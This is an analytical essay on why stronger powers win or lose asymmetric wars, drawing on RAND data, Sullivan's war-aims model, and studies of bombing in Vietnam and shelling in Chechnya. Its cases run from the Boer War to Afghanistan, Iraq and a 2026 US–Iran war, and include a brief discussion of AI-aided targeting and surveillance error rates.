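Insurgents often get supplies from abroad, which a government may be unable to cut off by controlling its own population. In the Greek civil war, communist fighters could retreat into Yugoslavia, rest and return. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, had broken with the Soviet Union while the Greek communists stayed loyal to it, and in July 1949 he closed the border. The rebellion collapsed within months, although the Greek army had also improved by then. RAND found that governments lost every war in which foreign regular troops fought for the insurgents, unless foreign regulars also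 fought for the government.

RAND also scored each government on 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. In all 59 wars, the government won if it had more good practices than bad and lost otherwise. This is weak evidence that the scores could forecast a war's outcome, because RAND took them from the decisive phase of each war and already knew who had won. Some of the practices, such as making people feel secure, nearly describe victory itself. Even the finding about supplies may partly reverse cause and effect, because a losing movement finds it harder to attract recruits and money.

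A forecaster in the middle of a war has much less evidence to work with. In the wars that governments eventually won, the insurgents were ahead at the end of 32 of the 58 earlier phases. These governments took a median of 11 years to win, and victory usually came nearly six years after their good practices first clearly outnumbered the bad.

### Afghanistan, 2001–2021

RAND's list ended before the result of the American war in Afghanistan was known, so that war is a fairer test of its conclusions. The United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban government within about two months in late 2001, partly because many local commanders changed sides or went home. The Taliban's leaders regrouped in Pakistan and by 2006 were waging a large insurgency. Foreign troop numbers peaked in 2011, at about 100,000 Americans and some 40,000 from allied countries.

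The American government's auditor for the war, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, reported in August 2021 that the United States had spent $837 billion on the fighting and $145 billion on reconstruction. By its count, the war had killed 2,443 American troops, 1,144 allied troops, at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police, and more than 48,000 civilians.

The refuge in Pakistan stayed open throughout. Some Afghan government commanders collected pay for soldiers who did not exist. RAND had warned that no foreign army in its list had won when the local government lacked commitment, and that warning held up well. But a forecaster would still have had to judge how committed the Afghan government's side was, and the 66,000 deaths on its side show that many of its soldiers were willing to fight.

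In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that excluded the Afghan government. President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. On paper the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, and Biden estimated the Taliban at 75,000. In June American intelligence agencies reportedly thought the government could survive for six months to a year after the Americans left. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

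Many governors and commanders negotiated their surrender, often with little fighting. Those who expected the Taliban to soon be in power had strong reason to make terms early, and each surrender made the next more likely. Material power also mattered. The Afghan army had a headcount of 300,000, but it had relied on American air strikes and on foreign contractors to keep its own aircraft flying, and it was losing both.

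The collapse also shows a problem with Edelstein's advice that an occupier should make a credible promise to leave because doing so reduces nationalist resentment. Officials and informers who help an occupier need to believe that it will protect them for years. A promise to leave may frighten them unless the local government is strong enough to protect them itself.

### Surveillance and AI-aided targeting

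Mechanised armies might now get the information they lack from drones, intercepted calls and face recognition, using artificial intelligence to sort through it. If so, the results of past insurgencies would be a poor guide to future ones.

The difficulty is that insurgents are usually a small minority. Suppose 1,000 insurgents live among 99,000 civilians, and a program correctly flags 900 of the insurgents. How useful its list is depends almost entirely on how often it flags a civilian by mistake:

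share of flags that are correct = insurgents flagged ÷ (insurgents flagged + civilians flagged)

| Civilians wrongly flagged | Number of civilians flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 90% |

An army that arrested everyone on the list would behave much like the 4th Infantry Division if the program had the error rate in the first row. If it had the rate in the last row, the army would have largely solved the identification problem. A program could in principle reach that level, but measuring its error rate requires finding out who the flagged people really are, which again takes local knowledge. Insurgents can also change their habits, for example by giving up telephones.

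The best-documented recent use of AI in targeting comes from a different kind of war, the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

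If the officials are right about the outdated intelligence, the army could process information much faster than it could check it. An analyst who knows that a building has become a school can correct the record, but a faster system using the old record just makes the same mistake sooner. Iran is also an easier problem than an insurgency in one respect, because aerial cameras can show a state's bases and launch sites but not which farmer stores weapons for the rebels.

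Surveillance probably helps most where a government already has control. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes a data platform that flags people for police to investigate in Xinjiang, in western China. The platform works alongside dense networks of checkpoints, police stations and officials who visit homes, and the authorities detained very large numbers of people who had done nothing violent. American forces in Afghanistan had drones, intercepted calls, and fingerprint and iris scans, but they lacked such officials in much of the countryside.

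## The view that the stronger side's aims decide

The United States took about two months to overthrow the Taliban government in 2001, but failed over the next twenty years to secure a new one. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues that such differences come from the stronger side's aims. Force alone can remove a government, but a new one lasts only if enough people obey it.

### Aims that need the opponent's consent

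Sullivan places the stronger side's aims on a scale from brute-force to coercive. The stronger side can achieve a brute-force aim, such as seizing and holding a province, without its opponent's consent. It can achieve a coercive aim, such as getting the opponent to give up a weapons programme, only if the opponent changes its behaviour.

| Aim | What the weaker side has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
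| Take or defend territory | Nothing, once its army has gone | Kuwait, 1991 |
| Remove a government | Nothing, once its leaders have lost power | Iraq, April 2003 |
| Keep a friendly government in power | Stop fighting that government, or at least stop helping those who do | Afghanistan after 2001 |
| Change a policy | Decide to act differently and keep doing so | Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo, 1999 |

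The stronger side's type of aim affects which side controls how much effort winning takes. A state that wants to seize a province can estimate the effort from the size of the army defending it. If it wants a change of policy, it has to keep hurting its opponent until the opponent gives in, so the effort depends on how much harm the weaker side will tolerate, which is hard to measure before the war.

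Sullivan concludes that strong states are most likely to misjudge the losses a war will require when their aims are coercive. An invented example shows how this alone could produce defeats. Suppose a strong state would accept up to 10 units of losses either to seize territory or to coerce a policy change, and expects 8 in each case. Its estimate for the territory is accurate to within 2, so it will lose between 6 and 10 units and see the war through. The policy change could require anything from 2 to 14 units, with every value equally likely. The average is still 8, but in a third of cases the required losses exceed 10 and the state gives up.

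Strong states tend to stay out of wars that would obviously require too much sacrifice, and this selection effect probably raises their success rate in wars fought for brute-force aims. It raises the rate less in wars fought for coercive aims, because strong states often cannot tell in advance which wars over policy are hopeless.

### The record since 1945

Sullivan tested the argument in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), which covers 122 wars and military interventions since 1945. In each, the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The major power failed in about 48 of them (39 percent). A University of Georgia press release about the research, *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*, counts every failure as a victory for the weaker side, much as Arreguín-Toft does.

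In Sullivan's analysis, the predicted chance of success was over 75 percent for brute-force aims and 20 percent for fully coercive ones. Her later work found a similar difference. According to a summary of her publications in her Scholars Strategy Network profile, interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and 75 percent succeeded. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half succeeded.

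Military help to the target and the presence of a local government ally also made a significant difference. Relative capabilities, strategy and type of government did not. These null results are less damaging to the rival explanations than they look:

- **Power:** Every strong side on the list is a major power, so the comparison is between large advantages and enormous ones. It cannot show what would happen if the advantage disappeared, or how regional powers fare against weaker neighbours.
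- **Type of government:** Only five countries supply all the strong sides, so a comparison of democracies with autocracies is largely a comparison of the United States, Britain and France with Russia and China.
- **Strategy:** Aims and strategies tend to go together, because an army sent to take territory usually attacks the army defending it. Once a model takes account of the aim, there may be little left for strategy to explain.

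Sullivan accepts that strategy and resolve play some part, but doubts that either explains the overall pattern. She argues that a powerful state can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and switch to a better one. The US Army's experience in Vietnam suggests that switching is harder than she implies. Her argument about resolve is stronger. Many analysts expected a difficult war in 1991 because they thought Iraq's army was highly resolved, but it lost quickly.

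Sullivan's *Who Wins?* (2012) combines the older views. It finds that military strength matters most when the stronger side has a brute-force aim, and that tolerance for losses matters most when the aim is coercive. This would explain why Beckley found that power predicts the winners of most wars between states, while Mack found that it did little to help France in Algeria.

Aims also seem to improve forecasts more than strategies do. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, weaker sides thwarted almost two-thirds of the interventions that needed their compliance. If three-quarters of the brute-force interventions succeeded, an overall success rate of 61 percent implies that about two-thirds of all the interventions had brute-force aims. Predicting success for brute-force aims and failure for the rest would then be right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always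 picking the strong side. On Arreguín-Toft's list, knowing the strategies raised accuracy by only four percentage points. The lists differ, though, and the 70 percent estimate combines rounded figures.

### Working the model

Sullivan's model is a logit, a standard formula for outcomes that can go only two ways. Each feature of a war adds to or subtracts from a score, and the formula turns the score into a probability:

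chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718

A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance of success. Each additional point multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.718. However high or low the score, the chance stays between 0 and 100 percent. A computer sets the weight of each feature so that the probabilities fit the known results as closely as possible.

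For an intervention with 10,000 ground troops, no local ally and no outside help for the target, the model gives the following chances for the three classes of aim. Each score corresponds to a percentage.

| Class of aim | Score | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force | 1.05 | 2.85 to 1 | 74% |
| Intermediate | −0.49 | 0.61 to 1 | 38% |
| Fully coercive | −1.66 | 0.19 to 1 | 16% |

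In the first row, e^(−1.05) is 0.35, and 1 divided by 1.35 is 0.74. Changing the aim from brute-force to fully coercive divides the odds of success by about 15, even with the same army and opponent.

The University of Georgia reports that Sullivan's model was right in 80 percent of conflicts. Always predicting success would produce about twice as many errors. But Sullivan may have tested the model on the same conflicts she used to build it. Two of its best-known results, a 93 percent chance of success for the United States in the Gulf War and 7 percent for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, call for the same caution because both wars had ended long before she built the model.

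### Kuwait, 1990–91

The Gulf War shows that the same goal can be either coercive or brute-force, depending on how the strong side pursues it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. For more than five months the United States and its allies tried to make it leave, using sanctions and then a United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991, but Iraq stayed. The allies then bombed its forces for over five weeks and drove them out with a ground attack that lasted about 100 hours.

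The allies' goal was the same throughout, but after January they no longer needed Iraq's agreement to achieve it. They could do without that agreement only because they were so much stronger. Power therefore affects results partly by letting a state choose brute force. Sullivan's test of relative capabilities would not capture this effect if the model already controls for the aim.

The United States also kept its aims narrow. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025) describes them as ejecting Iraq from Kuwait and destroying most of its capacity for future aggression. The American government left Saddam Hussein in power as a counterweight to Iran.

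However, the peace terms included a coercive aim. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors confirm it. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had largely given up the weapons but had not convinced its opponents that it had. A strong side with a coercive aim may therefore not recognise that it has succeeded.

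### Iraq after 2003

The March 2003 invasion of Iraq achieved its brute-force aim, the removal of Saddam Hussein's government, in three weeks. In Sullivan's model, that aim had an almost 70 percent chance of success. Once the aim became maintaining the authority of a new government that much of the population did not support, the chance fell to just under 26 percent, with an expected duration of about ten years.

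A researcher counting victories can code Iraq as one war that succeeded, one that failed, or two wars with opposite results. If brute-force successes often lead to coercive wars, counting the two stages separately makes the use of force look more effective than it is. An American president in 2003 who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and leave a secure government behind needed both stages to succeed. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of both is 0.70 × 0.26, or about 18 percent.

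A forecaster in early 2003 would also have had to foresee the second aim, which was possible because somebody has to govern a country after an invader removes its rulers. Defense Priorities notes that the United States has repeatedly overthrown governments without much difficulty and then become stuck in costly occupations, and that objectives tend to multiply as a war continues.

Sullivan published her forecast in 2007, during the war, so it is a fairer test. She was roughly right about the duration, because American troops left in December 2011, after eight years and nine months. The result is harder to judge. Violence had fallen sharply by then, and the government the United States had helped create was in power. But in June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew out of the insurgency, captured Mosul and much of northern and western Iraq. American aircraft and troops returned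 to help the government, which declared victory in December 2017.

Iraq's elected system of government has survived, so by a lenient standard the United States succeeded against odds of about three to one. By a stricter standard it failed, because the Iraqi government nearly collapsed within three years of the American withdrawal and never gained full control of the armed groups on its territory. In 2026, Iraqi militias fought on Iran's side against the United States. Either result is compatible with a 26 percent forecast.

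### The American strikes on the Houthis in 2025

The Houthis are an Iran-allied movement that controls Yemen's capital and most of its northwest. In November 2023 they began attacking ships in the Red Sea and described the attacks as support for the Palestinians in Gaza. On 15 March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a bombing campaign to make them stop. The aim was coercive, because the Houthis could launch missiles and drones from many places and the United States was not going to occupy all of those places.

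The campaign lasted about seven weeks. On 6 May Oman announced a truce under which the United States stopped bombing and the Houthis stopped attacking American ships. The truce did not cover Israel, and in July the Houthis sank two merchant ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. The United States achieved a narrow version of its aim. Even that gain is uncertain, because the Houthis had paused their attacks on merchant ships in January, during a ceasefire in Gaza.

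The bombing also did little lasting damage to the Houthis' supplies. American forces struck the port of Ras Isa in April 2025 to cut off the group's fuel and revenue. MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities* (2026) still describes Ras Isa as the main port for fuel imports into Houthi territory. A Saudi-led coalition said it had attacked the port again on 29 November 2026.

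The Houthis stayed mostly out of the first months of the war on Iran in 2026 and did not significantly disrupt shipping in the Red Sea. The earlier bombing may have deterred them, but they may also have had other reasons. In September they launched an offensive in Yemen. By late November they were claiming attacks on the port of Jeddah and on gas facilities in eastern Saudi Arabia, though Saudi authorities had not confirmed them. Any restraint the United States gained in 2025 depended on a decision the Houthis could reverse.

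### The war on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Trump announced several aims at once, which the Stimson Center lists as destroying Iran's missiles and navy, ending the threat from the armed groups it supports, and guaranteeing that it would never obtain a nuclear weapon. Trump also hinted that Iranians should overthrow their government, and on 6 March he demanded unconditional surrender.

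In June, Andy Sullivan (2026) compared the aims with the results in a Reuters report, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* The table combines those findings with later news. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz became an American aim only after Iran closed it.

| American aim | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the navy | Force | The US military said in May that it had destroyed 161 ships |
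| Destroy the missiles and missile industry | Mostly force | After a month, about a third of the missiles were gone and another third were probably damaged, destroyed or buried. Iran was still firing missiles in June |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Force against known sites, and Iran's cooperation in accounting for its uranium | In May, American intelligence thought Iran could build a weapon in under a year, the same as before the war |
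| End support for armed groups abroad | Iran's compliance | Iran has not agreed, though its network is weaker |
| Remove the government | Ground troops or a successful revolt | Khamenei's son is supreme leader |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Iran's compliance, or constant protection of ships | Attacks on tankers continued in December |

The United States did best where it needed only force, as Sullivan's theory predicts. But destroying Iran's navy did not secure the sea, because Iran still used speedboats, mines, drones and missile boats to close the Strait of Hormuz to most merchant ships. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait.

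The nuclear aim has the same difficulty as the disarmament of Iraq. American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 had already destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let international inspectors into those sites since and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, also remains uninspected (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Without inspectors or soldiers on the ground, the United States cannot be sure where the uranium is.

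The survival of Iran's government is consistent with Sullivan's theory, even though Sullivan classes regime removal as a brute-force aim. In 2012, *Who Wins?* limited its claim that strong states almost always succeed at removing governments to cases where they use ground forces directly, and the United States did not invade Iran. The Business Standard's *US-Iran peace deal* quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer as saying, "It's hard to get regime change using air power alone." Without an invasion, the aim depended on Iranians overthrowing the government themselves, which made it much less of a brute-force aim.

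Air power can still achieve a coercive aim. In 1999 Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing, though it had also lost hope of Russian support and faced a possible ground invasion.

A researcher coding the outcome of the Iran war could defend almost any result. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* notes that some American goals were limited and others expansive. Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), written after a ceasefire in April, found that American forces had badly weakened Iran's military but had not fully achieved some stated objectives. By July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded that Washington had not achieved its central objectives. Trump has repeatedly said the main goal is to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. By that standard the United States has not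 yet succeeded, but the war is not over.

By closing the strait, Iran caused an energy crisis that reached far beyond the battlefield. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?* argues that the crisis forced Trump to stop fighting before achieving several of his objectives. The US military had spent about $48 billion on the war by November, a small sum for an economy that size, but higher fuel prices affected almost every voter. That month the Republicans lost control of Congress, and many observers partly blamed the war.

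The two countries signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Trump did not withdraw after the election defeat. That fits another finding, from a study Sullivan co-wrote on interventions by powerful democracies, that right-wing governments tend to fight on as their approval falls, while left-wing ones become more likely to bring troops home.

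Each side is trying to make the other give in first. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States is blockading Iran's ports and has turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels. Trump argues that the United States needs neither a deal nor new attacks because the blockade is choking Iran's economy.

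American forces have also begun to pursue the aim without needing Iran's consent, much as the allies did in Kuwait. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of oil. That much oil equals roughly a hundred days of the strait's prewar traffic. But the allies had to drive Iraq's army out only once in 1991, whereas American forces have to protect ships for as long as Iran keeps attacking them. Trump has said the escorts can continue for as long as necessary.

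## Whether weaker sides survive only because stronger sides hold back

According to Arreguín-Toft, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would mean virtual genocide. The United States did not go that far, and it lost. The rival explanations disagree most about what happens when a strong side accepts any level of destruction.

Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrilla warfare depends on the attacker showing some moral restraint. If the attacker shows none, the guerrillas may lose the villagers who feed and inform them, and may eventually have nobody left to win for. Mack's explanation is also weaker in this case, because a strong side that can destroy its opponent quickly does not need a patient public. But the identification problem suggests that weaker sides don't survive only because of restraint, since an army that can't tell insurgents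 from bystanders may create more insurgents by causing more destruction.

### The Caucasus and South Africa

Arreguín-Toft's example of unrestrained war defeating guerrillas is the Murid War, in which Russia felled the forests that sheltered its Muslim opponents in the Caucasus. He counts this as barbarism partly because deliberately destroying an opponent's natural environment violates the laws of war. But felling trees removed the Murids' cover rather than the people who supported them, and Russia took 29 years to win. Arreguín-Toft also lists the war among those in which conciliation affected the outcome. Lyall (2009) notes in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* that whole villages in nineteenth-century Chechnya went over to the Russians for protection. The case shows that guerrillas need a refuge, but it is weaker evidence of what mass killing achieves.

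The South African War is a closer test. In March 1900 the British captured Bloemfontein, the capital of one of the two Boer republics. The surviving Boer commanders met and split almost evenly over whether to surrender or fight on as guerrillas. According to Arreguín-Toft, they decided to fight on because they trusted the British to behave decently, which mattered because guerrillas have to leave their families within the enemy's reach.

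The British commander, Lord Kitchener, set out to cut off supplies to the mounted Boer units, called commandos. British columns burned farms, killed or took livestock, and moved families into concentration camps. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died there, roughly a tenth of the republics' Boer population. Arreguín-Toft says this was more than the combatant deaths on both sides combined. At least 14,000 black Africans died in separate camps. Arreguín-Toft says the British did not intend the deaths, most of which came from disease.

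The remaining commandos surrendered in May 1902. The camps' contribution to this is hard to judge, because they removed the farms' workers and informants but also freed the fighters from looking after their families. Late in 1901 Kitchener told his columns to stop bringing families in, which left the commandos with hungry dependants on land the British had stripped. This suggests the loss of food and shelter hurt the Boers' war effort more than the deaths in the camps did.

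Britain did not get everything it wanted from the Boer War. The peace treaty promised the Boers eventual self-government, and by 1910 one of their generals, Louis Botha, was prime minister of a united South Africa. Securing Europe, a European history project, uses the war as an example of how victory through ruthless attrition can leave a long and troubled legacy.

### Bombing in South Vietnam

Some American officers in Vietnam thought that destroying villages would defeat the guerrillas. One general told a reporter that the way to deal with guerrillas was to blast villages until the peasants moved to refugee camps: "No villages, no guerrillas: simple." The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam.

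Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tested the idea on more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. American district advisers had rated each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full Vietcong control. Pilots' reports showed where the bombs fell. Kocher and colleagues counted a hamlet as bombed if aircraft had attacked within two kilometres of its centre in September, then checked who controlled it in December.

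Of the hamlets the Vietcong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed were still under full Vietcong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. In every other category of control, bombed hamlets also did worse for the government.

These figures alone don't show that bombing caused the difference. Aircraft hit hamlets under full Vietcong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, and the Vietcong may have been strongest in the places bombed most. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. Among the matched hamlets, bombing made a hamlet under full Vietcong control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way, a little over half the raw difference.

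They also used the ratings from July and August to predict which hamlets aircraft would bomb in September, and estimated the effect of that predicted bombing while holding September's rating constant. This works only if the earlier ratings affected December's control through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object that this is unlikely, since past control of a hamlet probably helps predict its future control even without bombing.

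Dell and Querubin found a better source of nearly random variation. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number before printing it. Air Force planners used the printed number as one of several guides to where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was therefore printed as a 2 and was more likely to be hit than one that scored 2.51, which was printed as a 3. Hamlets just below and just above a threshold had been similar before they were scored. During a trial period in 1969, when planners did not receive the computer's scores, falling just below a threshold made no difference.

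The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village has a Vietcong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Vietcong's political organisation is active | +25 |
| The Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | −16 |
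| People take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

On average, 38 percent of villages had a guerrilla squad, so an increase of 27 percentage points is very large. The squads were part-time fighters from the village itself, so the Vietcong probably had not simply moved troops there. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing one village made its neighbours safer for the government. They also found that few people left, although officials had hoped bombing would drive peasants to the cities.

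This is strong evidence that bombing backfired in hamlets near the thresholds, but it doesn't cover what happens when an army empties a whole district. Lyall cites one province in the Mekong delta where massive shelling drove people into government camps and broke up the Vietcong's support networks. One communist official compared the shrinking safe areas to "a piece of meat drying in the sun."

### Shelling in Chechnya

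Russia reinvaded Chechnya in 1999, and by the spring of 2000 the rebels had switched from open battle to guerrilla war. Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on villages and towns between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

Much of this fire was close to random, which helps to separate the effects of the fire from the reasons for it. About 71 percent came from a base at Shali, whose gunners followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times and places to keep insurgents from moving freely. The rest came from Khankala, mostly because of drunken soldiers and accidents. Of the 147 settlements within range, 73 came under fire at least once.

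Lyall matched each place that was shelled with one that had not been shelled in the same period, based on population, poverty, altitude, recent insurgent attacks, recent Russian raids and several other factors. He then compared the number of insurgent attacks in both places in the 90 days before and after the strike.

| Average attacks per settlement | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
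| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks, or 24 percent of the earlier level in the shelled places. Lyall estimates that the strikes together prevented about 81 attacks and saved the lives of about 71 Russian and allied Chechen soldiers. By that estimate, the shelling killed nearly four residents for every soldier it saved.

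Attacks did not move to neighbouring villages. They fell there by about the same amount as in villages whose neighbours had not been shelled. Insurgents also did not seem to be waiting longer to take revenge. If they attacked at all, they were most likely to do so within two weeks. But Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about who wins a war from 90-day results. Siroky argues in *Random or Retributive?* that earlier research overlooked the timing and location of insurgents' responses, and that a short-term fall in attacks at the target does not prove that the violence works. Lyall's count also covers only Chechnya, so it leaves out the mass hostage-takings at a Moscow theatre in 2002 and a school in Beslan in 2004.

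Russia won the war in Chechnya, but shelling was only part of the reason. Russia also put a former rebel cleric, Akhmad Kadyrov, in charge there and recruited many former insurgents to fight those still resisting. A local human rights observer told Lyall that only 500 to 750 active fighters remained by 2005, compared with an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 at the start.

The historian Alexander Hill concludes that German repression during the Second World War held down partisan attacks in the region around the Russian village of Liakhovo until the autumn of 1943, when the wider war had clearly turned against Germany. After German tanks destroyed the village, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74, which could easily be misread as brutality creating resistance. Lyall, drawing on Hill, explains that the existing bands had split in half because it had become too dangerous to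 gather in large groups.

### Why the results differ

The Vietnamese and Chechen studies may disagree partly because Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control. As they point out, insurgents who fully control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so fewer attacks can mean either that the insurgents are losing or that they already control the village. But the difference in measures does not explain the whole disagreement, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased attacks as well.

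Another explanation is that Chechen villagers had more influence over the insurgents than Vietnamese villagers had over the Vietcong. American leaflets told Vietnamese villagers to make the Vietcong leave or expect death from the sky, but they were unarmed and could hardly expel a centralised organisation backed by North Vietnam. Chechen fighters mostly operated in small groups near their own villages and relied on their neighbours, who could press them to stop. Lyall suggests that shelling may have turned residents against the insurgents for endangering them, though he could not observe this directly.

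The amount of violence probably matters too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II* describes a study in which Zhukov examined more than 35,000 incidents of government violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, then checked the results against conflicts in 71 other countries. He found that a government does worst when it uses enough repression to anger the population but not enough to stop the rebels from escalating. If that is right, bombing a typical hamlet could have strengthened the Vietcong there, even though removing its entire population would have weakened them.

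Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, used the South African War to examine when indiscriminate violence can defeat an insurgency. According to Plakoudas (2015), in *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency*, Downes expects it to succeed only if the population and the area are both small, the insurgents are cut off from foreign allies, and the local people are already firmly committed to the insurgents. The last condition matters because where nearly everyone already supports the insurgents, there are few neutral people left for the violence to alienate.

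The table applies the first three conditions to five wars in which the strong side did great harm to civilians.

| War | Population | Area | Foreign help for the weak side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1899–1902 | Low hundreds of thousands of Boers | Larger than modern Germany | Little | Britain won |
| Cyrenaica (eastern Libya), 1928–32 | About 200,000 | Large, but the fighting centred on one upland | Little after Italy fenced the Egyptian border | Italy won |
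| Chechnya, from 1999 | About 1 million | Smaller than New Jersey | Limited | Russia won |
| South Vietnam, 1965–73 | At least 14 million | About ten times the size of Chechnya | Very large | The United States failed |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | About 13 million at the start | Larger than France | Very large | The Soviet Union failed |

Population and foreign help match the results, but area does not. The British overcame the size of the Boer republics by dividing them with barbed wire and about 8,000 blockhouses (small forts). Scholtz, who compared five wars in southern Africa, likewise finds that a government's chances improve as it confines insurgents to a smaller area. The size of the territory may therefore matter less than whether an army can seal it off.

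Five chosen wars cannot show which condition matters most, especially since the two with large populations also had generous foreign backers. But Afghanistan is strong evidence against the idea that weaker sides win only because their opponents hold back. The Soviet war killed perhaps a million Afghans and drove more than five million abroad, yet the resistance survived. Its fighters could rest and rearm in Pakistan, where they also drew recruits from refugee camps that Soviet forces could not reach.

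### Wars of extermination and the missing cases

Some colonial powers came close to removing the entire population. In Cyrenaica, Italian forces fought guerrillas from nomadic tribes that followed the Senussi, a Muslim religious order. Plakoudas writes that between 1928 and 1932 the Italians deported more than half of the nomads to concentration camps, marching them across the desert without provisions and shooting those who fell behind. Within three years, 40 percent of the prisoners had died of disease and starvation. The guerrillas lost their source of food, recruits and information, and the resistance ended.

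Wars of this kind are the most likely to be missing from Lyall and Wilson's list, which includes 105 insurgencies from before 1900. Their rules tend to exclude one-sided wars because a war must have at least 100 casualties on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Deaths in camps or on forced marches do not count as battle deaths.

Datasets of asymmetric wars can leave out conflicts in which the weaker side lost almost everything, such as the Black War in Tasmania. British colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians fought this war in the 1820s and early 1830s. Historians estimate that it killed a little over 200 colonists and several hundred Aboriginal Tasmanians. By the mid-1830s, only about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians were left in official custody, out of a population of several thousand in 1803, though disease also killed many. The war falls far short of Arreguín-Toft's threshold of 1,000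 battle deaths a year, and it is a borderline case under Lyall and Wilson's rules.

Nobody knows how many such wars are missing, but arithmetic shows how much they could matter. If states won 80 percent of the 105 recorded wars, close to their success rate before the First World War, they won 84.

| Missing wars added, all won by the state | State victories | State's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 of 105 | 80% |
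| 50 | 134 of 155 | 86% |
| 105 | 189 of 210 | 90% |

Doubling the list would raise the strong sides' win rate by only ten points, because that rate was already high. It would barely change the figures for recent decades, when strong sides have won about half of asymmetric wars.

The missing cases matter more for the question of restraint. If the lists leave out many of the wars in which the strong side fought without restraint, they contain mostly wars fought under some limit. Since 1950, weak sides have had a roughly even record against opponents who were mostly unwilling or unable to remove whole populations, so we can't use that record to estimate how often weak sides would survive without that limit.

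### Reasons for restraint

Strong sides hold back for different reasons. Moral belief is the hardest to isolate, because the same country often behaves differently from one war to the next. In a doctoral thesis, Scarinzi (2018) notes that Britain targeted the population indiscriminately in Kenya in the 1950s but tried to avoid harming civilians in Palestine and Cyprus. British moral standards can hardly have changed that much in the few years between these campaigns. Scarinzi instead explains such differences by the foreign threats a government perceives and how it seeks local allies.

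Formal rules are not good evidence of moral restraint either. Dell and Querubin cite a survey of American generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam. Only 19 percent said that, before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969, soldiers had carefully followed the rules on when they could fire. Another 15 percent said commanders had not particularly considered the rules in daily operations.

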